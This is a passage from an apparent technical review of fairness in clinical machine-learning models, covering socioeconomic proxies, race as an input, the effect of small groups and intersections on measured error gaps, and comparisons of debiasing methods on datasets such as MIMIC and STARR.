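Combining hospitals with different codes can create a racial gap in model performance. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston, because the Stanford data have no Hispanic category. Most of the Black patients also came from Boston, and most of the Asian patients from Stanford. When the team tested the models on patients from all hospitals together, 40 of 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, but none had one within Boston or within Stanford.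 The pooled comparison partly measured the difference between the hospitals.

### Insurance as a stand-in for income

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether insurance gaps are really age gaps. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group, 28% in the Medicaid group and 32% in the privately insured group. The team compared the insurance groups within each hospital, then within each hospital and age band:

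| Comparison of insurance groups | Models with a significant AUROC gap | Models with a significant FPR gap | Median FPR gap (points) | FPR gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within hospitals | 59 of 117 | 116 of 117 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Within hospitals and age bands | 0 of 117 | 18 of 117 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Among patients of similar age, the FPR gap was only slightly larger than chance would produce. This supports the suspicion that gaps between Medicare and private patients in other studies, such as Kakadiaris's, mostly reflect age. It doesn't rule out an effect of income, because the groups within each age band were so small that the test would typically have missed even a large AUROC gap, up to about 0.1.

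The insurance codes also change between versions of MIMIC-IV. In the lactate study, which used data from 2008 to 2019, the categories are Medicare, Medicaid and "Other", which covers 45% of patients. The study reports a result for "private insurance", but that group is apparently the "Other" category, which would also include uninsured patients. Versions since 3.0 separate privately insured from self-paying patients, so two MIMIC-IV studies can report insurance gaps for different groups of people.

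Medicaid should be a better indicator of poverty than Medicare, but it misclassifies some groups more than others. Makkad, Saini and colleagues (*Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status*, 2024) studied 1.26 million births in Ohio. They counted a family as having low socioeconomic status if the parent giving birth had not finished high school. They then checked how well two common substitutes, having Medicaid or no insurance and living in a deprived neighborhood, identified these families.

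| Substitute | Children | Low-status families it identified | Other families it wrongly counted as low-status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid or no insurance | Black | 94.0% | 73.0% |
| Medicaid or no insurance | White | 90.4% | 33.0% |
| Deprived neighborhood | Black | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| Deprived neighborhood | White | 53.7% | 19.0% |

By this standard, both substitutes make Black families look poorer than they are far more often than they do White families. An error gap between insurance groups may therefore be partly a racial gap. However, the standard is debatable, because only 13% of the parents had not finished high school, and a parent with a high school diploma can still have a very low income. Medicaid eligibility depends on income, so some of the families judged to be wrongly counted as poor probably were poor.

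### Neighborhood and housing measures

Researchers who have patients' addresses can use them to estimate socioeconomic status. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks neighborhoods by income, education, housing and similar measures, so everyone in a neighborhood gets the same score. HOUSES, the index in the asthma study, uses the value, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms of a person's own home.

The two indexes identify mostly different people. Among the 3,041 participants with committee diagnoses in the study by Liu and colleagues, HOUSES classed 652 as having low status. The national version of the ADI classed only 78 of these 652 as low (12%), and a version that ranks neighborhoods within the state classed 261 as low (40%). Part of the mismatch comes from the cutoffs, since only 129 participants lived in an area with a low national rank, which limited the overlap to at most 20%.

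The choice of index also changes the size of the gap. The table shows how much higher the balanced error rate was for the low-status group than for the others, in percent:

| Model | National ADI | State ADI | HOUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.4 | 30.3 | 8.1 |
| Logistic regression | 33.6 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Support vector machine | 6.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 34.7 | 7.0 | 17.6 |

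No index consistently gives the largest gap. The paper marks all these differences as statistically significant, but most of the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, and the test set included only about 40 people with low status by the national ADI. The results are too uncertain to show which index is best, but they show that a gap "by socioeconomic status" is hard to interpret without knowing how status was measured.

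In the Netherlands, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*. They linked the records of 112,872 general practice patients to national statistics on household income and wealth, which were missing for only 0.6% of patients. Comparing patients of Dutch and non-Western background, they found that differences in income and wealth accounted for much of the link between background and hospital admission. Unmeasured differences between the groups could also have contributed.

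A US hospital can't easily repeat this analysis because its records have no comparable link to its patients' finances. The Dutch categories don't translate to the US either, because they depend on where a person or their parents were born. Someone with two Dutch-born parents counts as Dutch whatever their race.

### Race as a model input

Developers disagree about whether a model should use race to make predictions. Some object that race is a social category rather than a biological one, and that a doctor shouldn't judge a patient by a group average. The main argument for using race is accuracy. If discrimination, poverty or other conditions make an illness more common in one group, and the record doesn't measure those conditions, a model without race will underestimate that group's risk.

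Both sides can cite the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than White patients with the same result. Liu and colleagues cite this as a cause of delayed transplant referrals for Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which removing race made the equation underestimate kidney function more for Black patients than for White patients.

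Khor and colleagues then ran their own test on 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in a Southern California health system. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, with and without race and ethnicity as an input. Doctors would more closely monitor patients whose predicted risk was above 5%. Each gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst results among four racial and ethnic groups.

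| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope for Black patients (1 is ideal) | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| AUROC gap | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| FPR gap (points) | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| Gap in the share of recurrences missed (points) | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Recurrences missed, White patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Recurrences missed, Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |

The team concluded that including race made the model fairer, and calibration for Black patients improved substantially. Without race, the model predicted too much risk for low-risk Black patients and too little for high-risk ones. But including race also doubled the maximum version of the equalized odds gap (EO), from 8.9 to 17.8 points. The cancer returned more often in the three minority groups than among White patients, so using race raised their predicted risks, and more of them crossed the 5% threshold whether or not the cancer returned.

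The AUROC gap narrowed mostly because AUROC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76. No group's AUROC rose. Net benefit, which weighs missed recurrences against unnecessary tests, improved for Asian and Hispanic patients and fell for Black and White patients. These differences are small, and each minority group had only about 60 to 120 recurrences.

Using race doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, applied three diabetes models to national survey data and compared the predictions with national rates of new cases. The ARIC model, which uses race, predicted 2.31 times as many cases as occurred among White adults and 1.22 times as many among Black adults. The Prediabetes Risk Test, which doesn't use race, predicted 9.51 times as many among White adults and 5.05 times as many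 among Black adults. Its ratios were bound to be high because it screens people who may already have high blood sugar. In both models, the ratio was almost twice as high for White adults as for Black adults.

Removing race doesn't guarantee equal errors, because other inputs can carry similar information. The Boston death model had racial gaps although it never used race. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their X-ray models on radiology reports after deleting words for race, sex and age. These models had a typical racial gap in false positive rate of 9.2 points, compared with 8.9 points for the models trained on the original data. Adding a sentence that named the patient's race, sex and age band gave a gap of 10.2 points.

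Much of the disagreement depends on whether the outcome labels are right. In the delirium example, the true rate is 10% in both groups, but staff record delirium in 8% of group A and 5% of group B. If the groups are otherwise alike and equal in size, a model without group membership predicts 6.5% for both. A model with it predicts 8% and 5%, which matches the records better but underestimates group B's true rate by more. If the recorded difference were real, the model with group membership would be better.

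Calibration against the same records can't distinguish these two cases. The colorectal cancer study identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care that earlier research had validated, and all its patients belonged to one health system. Its labels are therefore probably more consistent across groups than delirium diagnoses would be. Including race is easier to defend there than in a model trained on diagnoses that some groups are less likely to receive.

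## Small groups and overlapping attributes

Even with complete records and correct labels, every measured gap is partly due to chance, because a different set of test patients would give a somewhat different result. Chance matters most in small groups, and the groups in fairness studies are often very small. In the three-dataset study by Wang and colleagues, chance alone could have produced a race gap as large as the one published for MIMIC-III.

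### How many events a gap rests on

The true positive rate (TPR) depends only on the patients who had the event. If a group has n₊ of them, the standard error of its TPR is:

SE(TPR) = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₊)

A group's total size affects the margin of error for the true positive rate only through n₊, the number of patients with the outcome. A group of 1,000 patients with an outcome frequency of 5% and a group of 200 with a frequency of 25% both have 50 such patients. If the model correctly flags 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either group. The false positive rate (FPR) is calculated from the patients without the outcome, who are usually far more numerous. In the group of 1,000, an FPR of 10% has a margin of error of about 2 points.

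The MIMIC-III test set in the three-dataset study has only about 54 patients with delirium, and the preprint doesn't give their race. If the test set's racial mix matched the Boston cohort of Röösli and colleagues and delirium were equally common in every group, about 38 would be White, 5 Black, 2 Hispanic, 1 Asian and 8 of another or unknown race.

Suppose the model caught 2 of the 5 Black patients' cases, a TPR of 40%. The standard error above would give an interval from −3% to 83%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval works better for small counts. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of events and z = 1.96, it is:

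(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model catches 2 of 5 cases among Black patients, its measured true positive rate (TPR) is 40%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 12% to 77%. The model could be missing from 23% to 88% of cases in this group. Catching one more case would raise the measured TPR to 60%.

### Why race can look worse than gender by chance

Chance also makes gaps look larger on average. Even if a model has the same true TPR in every group, the measured rates will differ a little. Most summary measures ignore the direction of these differences, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out. The effect is larger for an attribute with many small groups than for one with two large groups.

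Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrated the problem for six common summary measures, including the difference between the best and worst group. For the variance between groups, the inflation has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of SE² over the groups

If five groups each have 10 events and a true TPR of 60%, the true variance between groups is zero, but their measured TPRs would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The pairwise-average equalized odds gap (EO) that Wang and colleagues use is not one of the six measures, but the same reasoning applies to it because it averages absolute differences.

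The size of the effect in their study can be estimated roughly. Suppose the model treats all groups identically, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on MIMIC-III and 20% on MIMIC-IV. With the Boston cohort's mix of gender and race, the gaps for delirium would on average be:

| Dataset | Delirium cases in the test set | Gender: EO from chance alone (%) | Race: EO from chance alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
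| MIMIC-III | 54 | 5 | 14 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1,592 | 2 | 5 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the published EO on MIMIC-III was 3.3% for gender and 5.9% for race. On MIMIC-IV it was 2.8% for gender and 3.8% for race. The gap could be larger for race than for gender on both datasets even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Averaging over five runs would not remove the inflation, because it is already present in each run's gap.

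The published race gaps are smaller than the estimates in the table. The team may have merged the smallest racial groups or left them out, or its cohorts may have had a different racial mix. Without the number of events in each group, readers can't tell how much of the ranking is noise.

Lum and colleagues propose correcting the measured variance by subtracting the average squared standard error. They tested this on a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The smallest of the five racial groups had 0.9% of the people, and the smallest of the eight age groups had 0.1%. The TPR appeared to vary significantly by race and by age, but neither result was significant after the correction.

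They also found a flaw in the bootstrap, a popular way of calculating confidence intervals that repeatedly draws new samples from the test patients and recalculates the gap. This resampling adds a second round of noise. In simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance, the ordinary 95% intervals never included the true variance of zero. After the team corrected for both rounds of noise, more than 99% of the intervals included it.

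### Which gaps an audit can detect

Roy and colleagues approached the same problem from the other direction, by calculating the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. Their KAISEN audit uses this formula:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n₊)

Here n₊ is the number of events in the attribute's smallest group and p is a reference rate, set at 30%. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With nine events, the smallest detectable gap is 60 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 330 events.

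The team generated 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases and trained models to predict them. For each of 15 attributes, it measured the maximum version of EO. It then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counted how often the shuffled data had a gap as large as the real one. These are some of the results, averaged over the diseases:

| Attribute | EO, maximum version (%) | Events in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
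|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 50.9 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70.3 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |

Race had a larger gap than food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases because one of the five racial groups had only about nine events. Across all 15 attributes, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of diseases with a significant gap was 0.56, where 1 would mean the two orderings are identical. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that attribute raised the correlation to 0.78.

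The age gap was 11 points and never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the model was fair by age. The same caution applies to studies of real patients that found "no significant difference" between groups.

The ratio is only a rough guide, since the race gap was significant for 11 diseases despite being less than half its supposed detection limit. One reason may be that the formula covers only the TPR, while the gap can also come from the FPR, which is more precise. The gap sizes reflect the assumptions in the synthetic data, so they can't show which attribute has the largest gap in a real hospital.

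A team that plans an audit can calculate in advance how many patients it needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. With Var₁ and Var₂ for the variance of the measure in the two groups and q for the first group's share of the sample:

n = 2.8² × (Var₁/q + Var₂/(1 − q)) / (gap to detect)²

Comparing true positive rates (TPRs) between groups requires large samples when the outcome is rare, because each group's variance is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by its outcome frequency. Suppose 11% of ICU patients die and a model correctly predicts 60% of deaths in one group and 50% in another. Detecting that gap takes about 7,000 patients if the groups are equal in size, and about 20,000 if the smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample.

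Singh, Xia and colleagues also suggest that developers who audit their own models could reverse the burden of proof. In the usual test, a model is presumed fair until the data show otherwise, so an unfair model is more likely to pass when the audit includes too few patients. In a reversed test, the gap is presumed to be larger than some tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule that out.

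### Thirty combinations in MIMIC-IV

Auditing a model by one attribute at a time can miss errors that affect a group defined by several attributes, such as Black women with a particular type of insurance. Researchers call these groups intersections. In their study of ICU deaths, Al Noman and colleagues split MIMIC-IV patients into 30 intersections of five ethnicities, two genders and three types of insurance (Medicare, Medicaid and other).

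An LSTM was trained on 17,883 stays and tested on 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. Its final layers were then retrained on a sample with equal numbers from every combination of attributes, and the comparison used this adjusted model. The 30 groups in the test data ranged from 9 to 817 patients and from 1 to 101 deaths, with medians of about 46 patients and 5 deaths.

The adjusted model caught 80.5% of deaths among Black patients overall, but the rate varied widely between combinations. The intervals in this table are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts:

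| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths caught | TPR (%) | 95% interval (%) | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients, all | 472 | 41 | 33 | 80.5 | 66–90 | – |
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 94.4 | 74–99 | 11.6 |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 40.0 | 12–77 | 18.8 |
| Black men, Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 72.7 | 43–90 | 20.0 |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 28 | 68.3 | 53–80 | 15.3 |
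| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 78.2 | 69–85 | 23.0 |

The TPRs for the two groups of Black women differ by 54 points, but the lower one, 40%, is based on five deaths. Two more alarms among those five patients would have raised it to 80%, the same as for Black patients overall. Testing these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, 30 groups can form 435 pairs, and some of those would differ this much by chance. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40% figure is imprecise and use the contrast to illustrate how an overall rate can hide differences between subgroups.

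The data on false alarms support the argument that the differences are not confined to small groups. Among patients in the "Other" ethnicity category, the false positive rate was 37% for women and 34% for men with Medicare, compared with 21% for women and 23% for men with other insurance. Each of these four groups had between 90 and 180 survivors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference by insurance. White patients showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Age may explain the difference, since most Medicare patients are older.

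The evidence is weaker for missed deaths. Across the four largest groups of White patients, the TPR ranged from 68% to 78%, a spread that chance could produce. Over all 30 combinations, it ranged from 33% to 100%, but the extremes come from groups with very few deaths.

Reweighting, one of the fairness interventions the study compared, gives some patients more influence during training. It reduced the FPR to nearly zero in every group and did well on accuracy and AUROC. But its median TPR was only about 15% to 45%, depending on ethnicity, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other interventions. The reweighted model had few false positives because it predicted few deaths overall, so choosing a model by FPR alone would have favored the one that missed the most deaths.

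### Why combined groups have larger gaps

Studies of intersections usually report larger gaps than studies of single attributes. When the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group, this is partly arithmetic. The TPR for Black patients is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and Black men, so it lies between them. Splitting groups more finely can therefore widen the gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. This is at least partly why the race and insurance combination in the KAISEN audit had a larger gap than either attribute alone.

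Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, examined intersections in All of Us, a US research program that makes a particular effort to recruit volunteers from under-represented groups. They rebuilt two published models. One predicts bleeding within 90 days among people taking a common type of antidepressant, and the other predicts stroke within two years among people with atrial fibrillation. For the stroke model, the gaps were:

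| Measure | Race (points) | Gender (points) | Race and gender combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 13.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| FPR | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| TPR | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Combining the attributes barely widened the gaps in the share of patients flagged or the FPR. Race alone accounts for those gaps, even though the model used a separate alarm threshold for each group. The TPR gap, however, rose to 9.4 points. The test data contained 353 strokes, and 28% of the test patients were Black, so each of the two groups of Black patients would have had about 50 strokes. Even if the model had caught the same share of strokes in all four groups, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 10 points.

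Souligne and Subbian compared the observed gaps with those they would expect if group membership were random, and found the two similar for the stroke model. They suggest that the observed gaps come from other differences between the groups, such as chronic illness or medication. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for the TPR gap, and their results don't rule it out.

The bleeding results are harder to interpret because only 667 of 12,850 participants had a bleeding event and the study built a separate model for each of four drugs. Each drug's cohort included between 43 and 73 Asian participants. At the average bleeding rate, that is two to four events per cohort for Asian women and men combined, including participants in the training data. The measured unfairness exceeded the study's 10% tolerance for patients the models did not flag, but the confidence intervals for the groups overlapped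 widely. The data are too sparse to show whether these models are fair to Asian women and men.

The cohorts in the three-dataset study have the same limitation. Two genders, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. The MIMIC-III test set would have an average of 1.4 delirium cases per combination, so any differences measured between combinations would be almost entirely noise. The STARR and MIMIC-IV test sets would average nearly 40 cases per combination, but the smallest combinations would have far fewer.

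### What researchers can do about small groups

One response is to merge small groups, but *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) warns that this can erase these patients' experiences from the analysis. The merged group may also still be too small for a precise estimate. In the MIMIC-III example, a single category for everyone who isn't White would have only about 16 delirium cases, so a TPR of 60% would have a margin of error of about 24 points.

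Another response is to report how little can be concluded from a small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a model's predictions must be for a group of a given size before they count as evidence of bias. For example, suppose a model flags half of all patients but none of the four patients in one group. That would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, even though no more extreme result is possible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals over single estimates, which would let readers see such cases.

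Researchers can also use cross-validation to test on all of their existing data. They divide the patients into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every patient has been in a test set once. Each round produces a slightly different model, so the results describe the training method rather than a single finished model. In the MIMIC-IV study of ICU deaths, cross-validation would raise the number of deaths available for testing from 494 to 2,646, and the median combination would have about 27 deaths instead of 5. A TPR of 40% would then have a margin of error of about 18 points, which is wide but small enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the two groups of Black women.

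## Why a correction that works on one dataset can fail on another

Attempts to shrink error gaps also give evidence about where the gaps come from. Changing the training should help a group that training neglected, but it can't fix records that contain too little information about the group or the wrong outcomes. Ahmed similarly argues that the right correction for a surgical model depends on what produced the gap. Experiments on STARR and the MIMIC datasets suggest that training accounts for only part of the gaps. Many corrections made predictions worse for some patients, and several that worked in one setting did little or backfired in another.

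### Penalizing differences between groups

The most direct correction penalizes a model during training for treating groups differently. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested it on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. The databases were STARR, MIMIC-III and Optum, a collection of US insurance claims. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction error alone. The team instead minimized:

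prediction error + λ × penalty

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. For equalized odds, the penalty has this form, with R for the predicted risk:

penalty = Σ D(Pr(R | Y = y, G = a), Pr(R | Y = y)), summed over both outcomes y and all groups a

D measures the distance between two distributions. The penalty is zero if patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of predicted risks in every group.

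These penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups almost everywhere. Their effects on differences in calibration and ranking between groups varied from one combination to another.

The earlier example of young and old ICU patients shows why this loss occurs. A perfect estimate of risk had an AUROC of 0.90 among the young and 0.66 among the old. A zero penalty requires the same AUROC in both groups. No model using the same data can exceed 0.66 for the old patients, so the only way to reach zero is to rank the young patients less accurately.

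This result would be expected if many of the gaps came from differences between patients. It doesn't prove that better training is useless, because making predictions equal and making them better are separate goals. A penalty can also reduce unfairness with little loss of performance. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), the best penalized models cut a measure of average unfairness by 85%, or six percentage points. Their accuracy was within a point of the original model's 95%, and the true positive rate (TPR) rose by one point, so some of that gap was avoidable. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, though, because few patients had kidney failure and the original model identified only 37% of them.

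### Training for the worst-off group

In a later study, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues from the same research group aimed for the best possible predictions in every demographic group instead of equal ones. They predicted death, long stays and readmission for 212,140 STARR patients, and death in intensive care for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, a database of 208 US hospitals.

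Their ordinary model for deaths at Stanford had an overall AUROC of 0.827. Because nobody had corrected it, it gives a useful ranking of the attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.73 (under 30, and 75–89) | 0.89 (30–44) | 0.16 |
| Sex | 0.78 (men) | 0.85 (women) | 0.07 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 (White) | 0.84 (Asian, Hispanic and other) | 0.04 |

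Race had the smallest gap here, whereas it had the largest on STARR in the FairEHR-CLP study, though the outcomes, patients and measures all differ. From age 30 upward, AUROC fell as the death rate rose, which fits the severity explanation. The low AUROC for patients under 30 is uncertain because fewer than 1% of them died. The published confidence interval for men, 0.77 to 0.86, is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint.

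The team compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from every group
- choosing among trained models by their results for the worst-off group
- distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which repeatedly measures performance in each group and gives more weight to the groups doing worst

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has to define which group is "worst", which is difficult. The usual measure of training error was generally higher in groups with higher death rates, so weighting by it favors those groups whether or not the model could do better on them. The team also tried versions that adjusted for outcome frequency or group size, or that used AUROC.

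With few exceptions, the alternatives did not beat ordinary training for any group. One exception was at Stanford, where balanced batches roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 to about 0.0030. Black patients made up only 4% of the cohort, so their small numbers in the training data are a plausible cause of this gap. But the improvement was barely significant, and the team made many comparisons. Separate models also improved calibration for patients under 45.

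Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving on ordinary training may require more data or less noisy data. More patients help a model learn patterns already in the records, while better measurements or more reliable outcome labels add missing information. The experiments can't show which of these a given group needs. They could also have missed modest improvements, since the confidence interval for Black patients' AUROC ran from 0.77 to 0.87.

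### How FairEHR-CLP tries to remove gaps

Wang and colleagues built FairEHR-CLP on the idea that a model should represent two patients with the same medical condition similarly, whatever their demographics. The method first creates a synthetic counterpart for every training patient by randomly changing the patient's gender, race, ethnicity and insurance, and picking an age from a different ten-year band. A 55-year-old White man with diabetes might become a 60-year-old Black woman with diabetes.

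A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces artificial vital signs and laboratory results that resemble the real ones. One part of the GAN generates data while another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The language model Llama 2 paraphrases the clinical notes, and the researchers checked 100 of the paraphrased notes per dataset by hand.

The model then converts each real and synthetic patient into a list of numbers, called a vector. A "dynamic relevance" layer multiplies every number in it by a learned weight between 0 and 1, which lets the model play down some features. Contrastive learning pulls each patient's vector toward the counterpart's and away from those of other patients. The main part of its loss for patient k is:

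−log [exp(sim(eₖ, eₖ′) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(eₖ, eⱼ′) / τ)]

Here eₖ is the patient's vector, eₖ′ is the counterpart's, and the sum covers the counterparts of other patients in the same training batch. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. Training minimizes α × this fairness loss + (1 − α) × the prediction loss. For delirium on STARR, the best compromise was α = 0.6.

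This design should help if the model relies on race when the medical data would be enough. It can't supply the result of a blood test that nobody ordered, because the counterpart has the same sparse record. It may also remove useful information, because it teaches the model to treat patients of different ages as similar, even though delirium becomes more common with age.

### What happened without each component

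Wang and colleagues removed the two fairness components in turn. The table averages their results over delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission. EO is the pairwise-average equalized odds gap across all five attributes.

| Version | STARR: EO (%) | STARR: AUROC | MIMIC-III: EO (%) | MIMIC-III: AUROC | MIMIC-IV: EO (%) | MIMIC-IV: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 4.7 | 0.851 | 5.4 | 0.881 | 5.4 | 0.823 |
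| Dynamic relevance only | 4.3 | 0.858 | 5.0 | 0.891 | 4.9 | 0.842 |
| Contrastive learning only | 3.8 | 0.873 | 4.5 | 0.896 | 4.5 | 0.850 |
| Full model | 3.2 | 0.886 | 4.4 | 0.910 | 3.5 | 0.859 |
| Separate model without demographic data | 2.9 | 0.848 | 3.7 | 0.869 | 2.8 | 0.794 |

Both components narrowed the gaps on every dataset. Together they reduced EO by about a third on STARR and MIMIC-IV but by only a fifth on MIMIC-III, the smallest dataset. However, the Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI) fell most on MIMIC-III, by 39%, so the ablations don't show that the correction fails on small datasets.

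Without either component, the two MIMIC datasets had the same average EO. The difference between them in the full model comes mostly from one result, opioid use disorder on MIMIC-IV. For that result, one component alone lowered EO from 5.2% to 4.8% and the other lowered it to 4.3%, but together they lowered it to 1.5%. In the other eight comparisons, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. If that had also been true for opioid use disorder on MIMIC-IV, the MIMIC-IV average would have been about 4.3%, almost the same as MIMIC-III's.

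Even the version with neither component was trained on data that included the synthetic patients. These copies have random demographics, which weakens any link between demographics and outcomes, so a fully uncorrected version could have had larger gaps.

Removing contrastive learning also lowered accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the team's experiment on α, in which giving the fairness loss less weight generally raised accuracy. The results may conflict because the synthetic patients are less useful as extra training cases than as counterparts to real patients.

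A separate experiment varied the model's input data. With demographics alone, the average EO was 6.2% on STARR, 6.4% on MIMIC-III and 6.9% on MIMIC-IV. Adding vital signs, laboratory results and notes, as in the full model, reduced it to 3.2%, 4.4% and 3.5%. Missing medical information therefore seems to be one source of the gaps.

In the same experiment, demographics alone predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.82 on STARR, 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.80 on MIMIC-IV. These results are difficult to believe, because the retrained CMS readmission model reached only 0.74 in Maryland despite using detailed medical data. Either readmission rates differed enormously between demographic groups, in which case outcome frequency would probably be a major source of the gaps, or information about the outcome leaked into the inputs.

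### Leaving out demographic data

The model without demographic data had a lower EO than FairEHR-CLP on all nine combinations of task and dataset. Its EDDI was lower on seven and equal on two. Wang and colleagues call the two models' gaps comparable and emphasize FairEHR-CLP's better accuracy. FairEHR-CLP's average AUROC was about 0.04 higher on STARR and MIMIC-III and 0.065 higher on MIMIC-IV.

This suggests that part of the gap came from the model's use of demographics, similar to the colorectal cancer study, where adding race widened the gap in false positive rates. Without demographic data, the gap still averaged about 3% to 4%, so this remaining gap must come from the medical records or from chance.

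Hooman and colleagues found a similar pattern on MIMIC-III when they tested FAME against other corrections. FAME processes demographics, measurements and notes separately, then gives more weight to the types of data that appear fairer. After each round of training, it updates the weight w of data type m:

new wₘ = old wₘ + γ × (highest EDDI of any data type − EDDIₘ)

Here γ is the size of the update. FAME also adds EDDI to the training loss, in the squared form that avoids the sign problem. During training, the weight on demographics fell and the weights on measurements and notes rose.

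| Model on MIMIC-III | Death in the ICU: EO (%) | Death in the ICU: AUROC | Ventilation: EO (%) | Ventilation: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all types of data | 6.9 | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.83 |
| No demographic data | 5.8 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 9.9 | 0.93 | 15.7 | 0.84 |
| Fair Patient Model | 14.1 | 0.93 | 13.5 | 0.83 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 16.1 | 0.92 | 16.4 | 0.84 |
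| FAME | 4.3 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict patients' demographics from the model's internal vectors, and trains the model to prevent this. The Fair Patient Model gives under-represented groups more weight while it learns to represent patients. In the original study, FairEHR-CLP had smaller gaps than both methods on every MIMIC-III task, but here it had the largest gaps of all. All three methods had larger gaps than the simple model with equal weights, although that model may have kept FAME's fairness term in its loss.

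Two studies of the same database can therefore rank the same corrections in opposite orders when their patients, tasks and researchers differ. Leaving out demographics produced small gaps in both studies, but usually reduced accuracy.

FAME's explanation of why its method works is less certain. It measures the fairness of each data type with a small classifier that is never trained, so the classifier's errors partly reflect its random starting values. In predicting death, weighting the data types by fairness without the other component gave an EO of 7.0%, no better than equal weights. A model that used only clinical notes reached 4.8%, close to the full FAME model's result.

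### Correcting one attribute at a time

Most methods correct for a single attribute, according to *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025). This can create a gap on another attribute whenever the two are related in the data. Suppose 1,000 patients have the predicted event, and a hospital lowers the alarm threshold for Black patients until their TPR matches White patients':

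| Group | Patients with the event | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 200 | 65% | 65% |
| Black men | 100 | 40% | 54% |
| Black women | 400 | 50% | 64% |
| All White patients | 500 | 62% | 62% |
| All Black patients | 500 | 48% | 62% |
| All men | 400 | 55% | 58.5% |
| All women | 600 | 55% | 64.3% |

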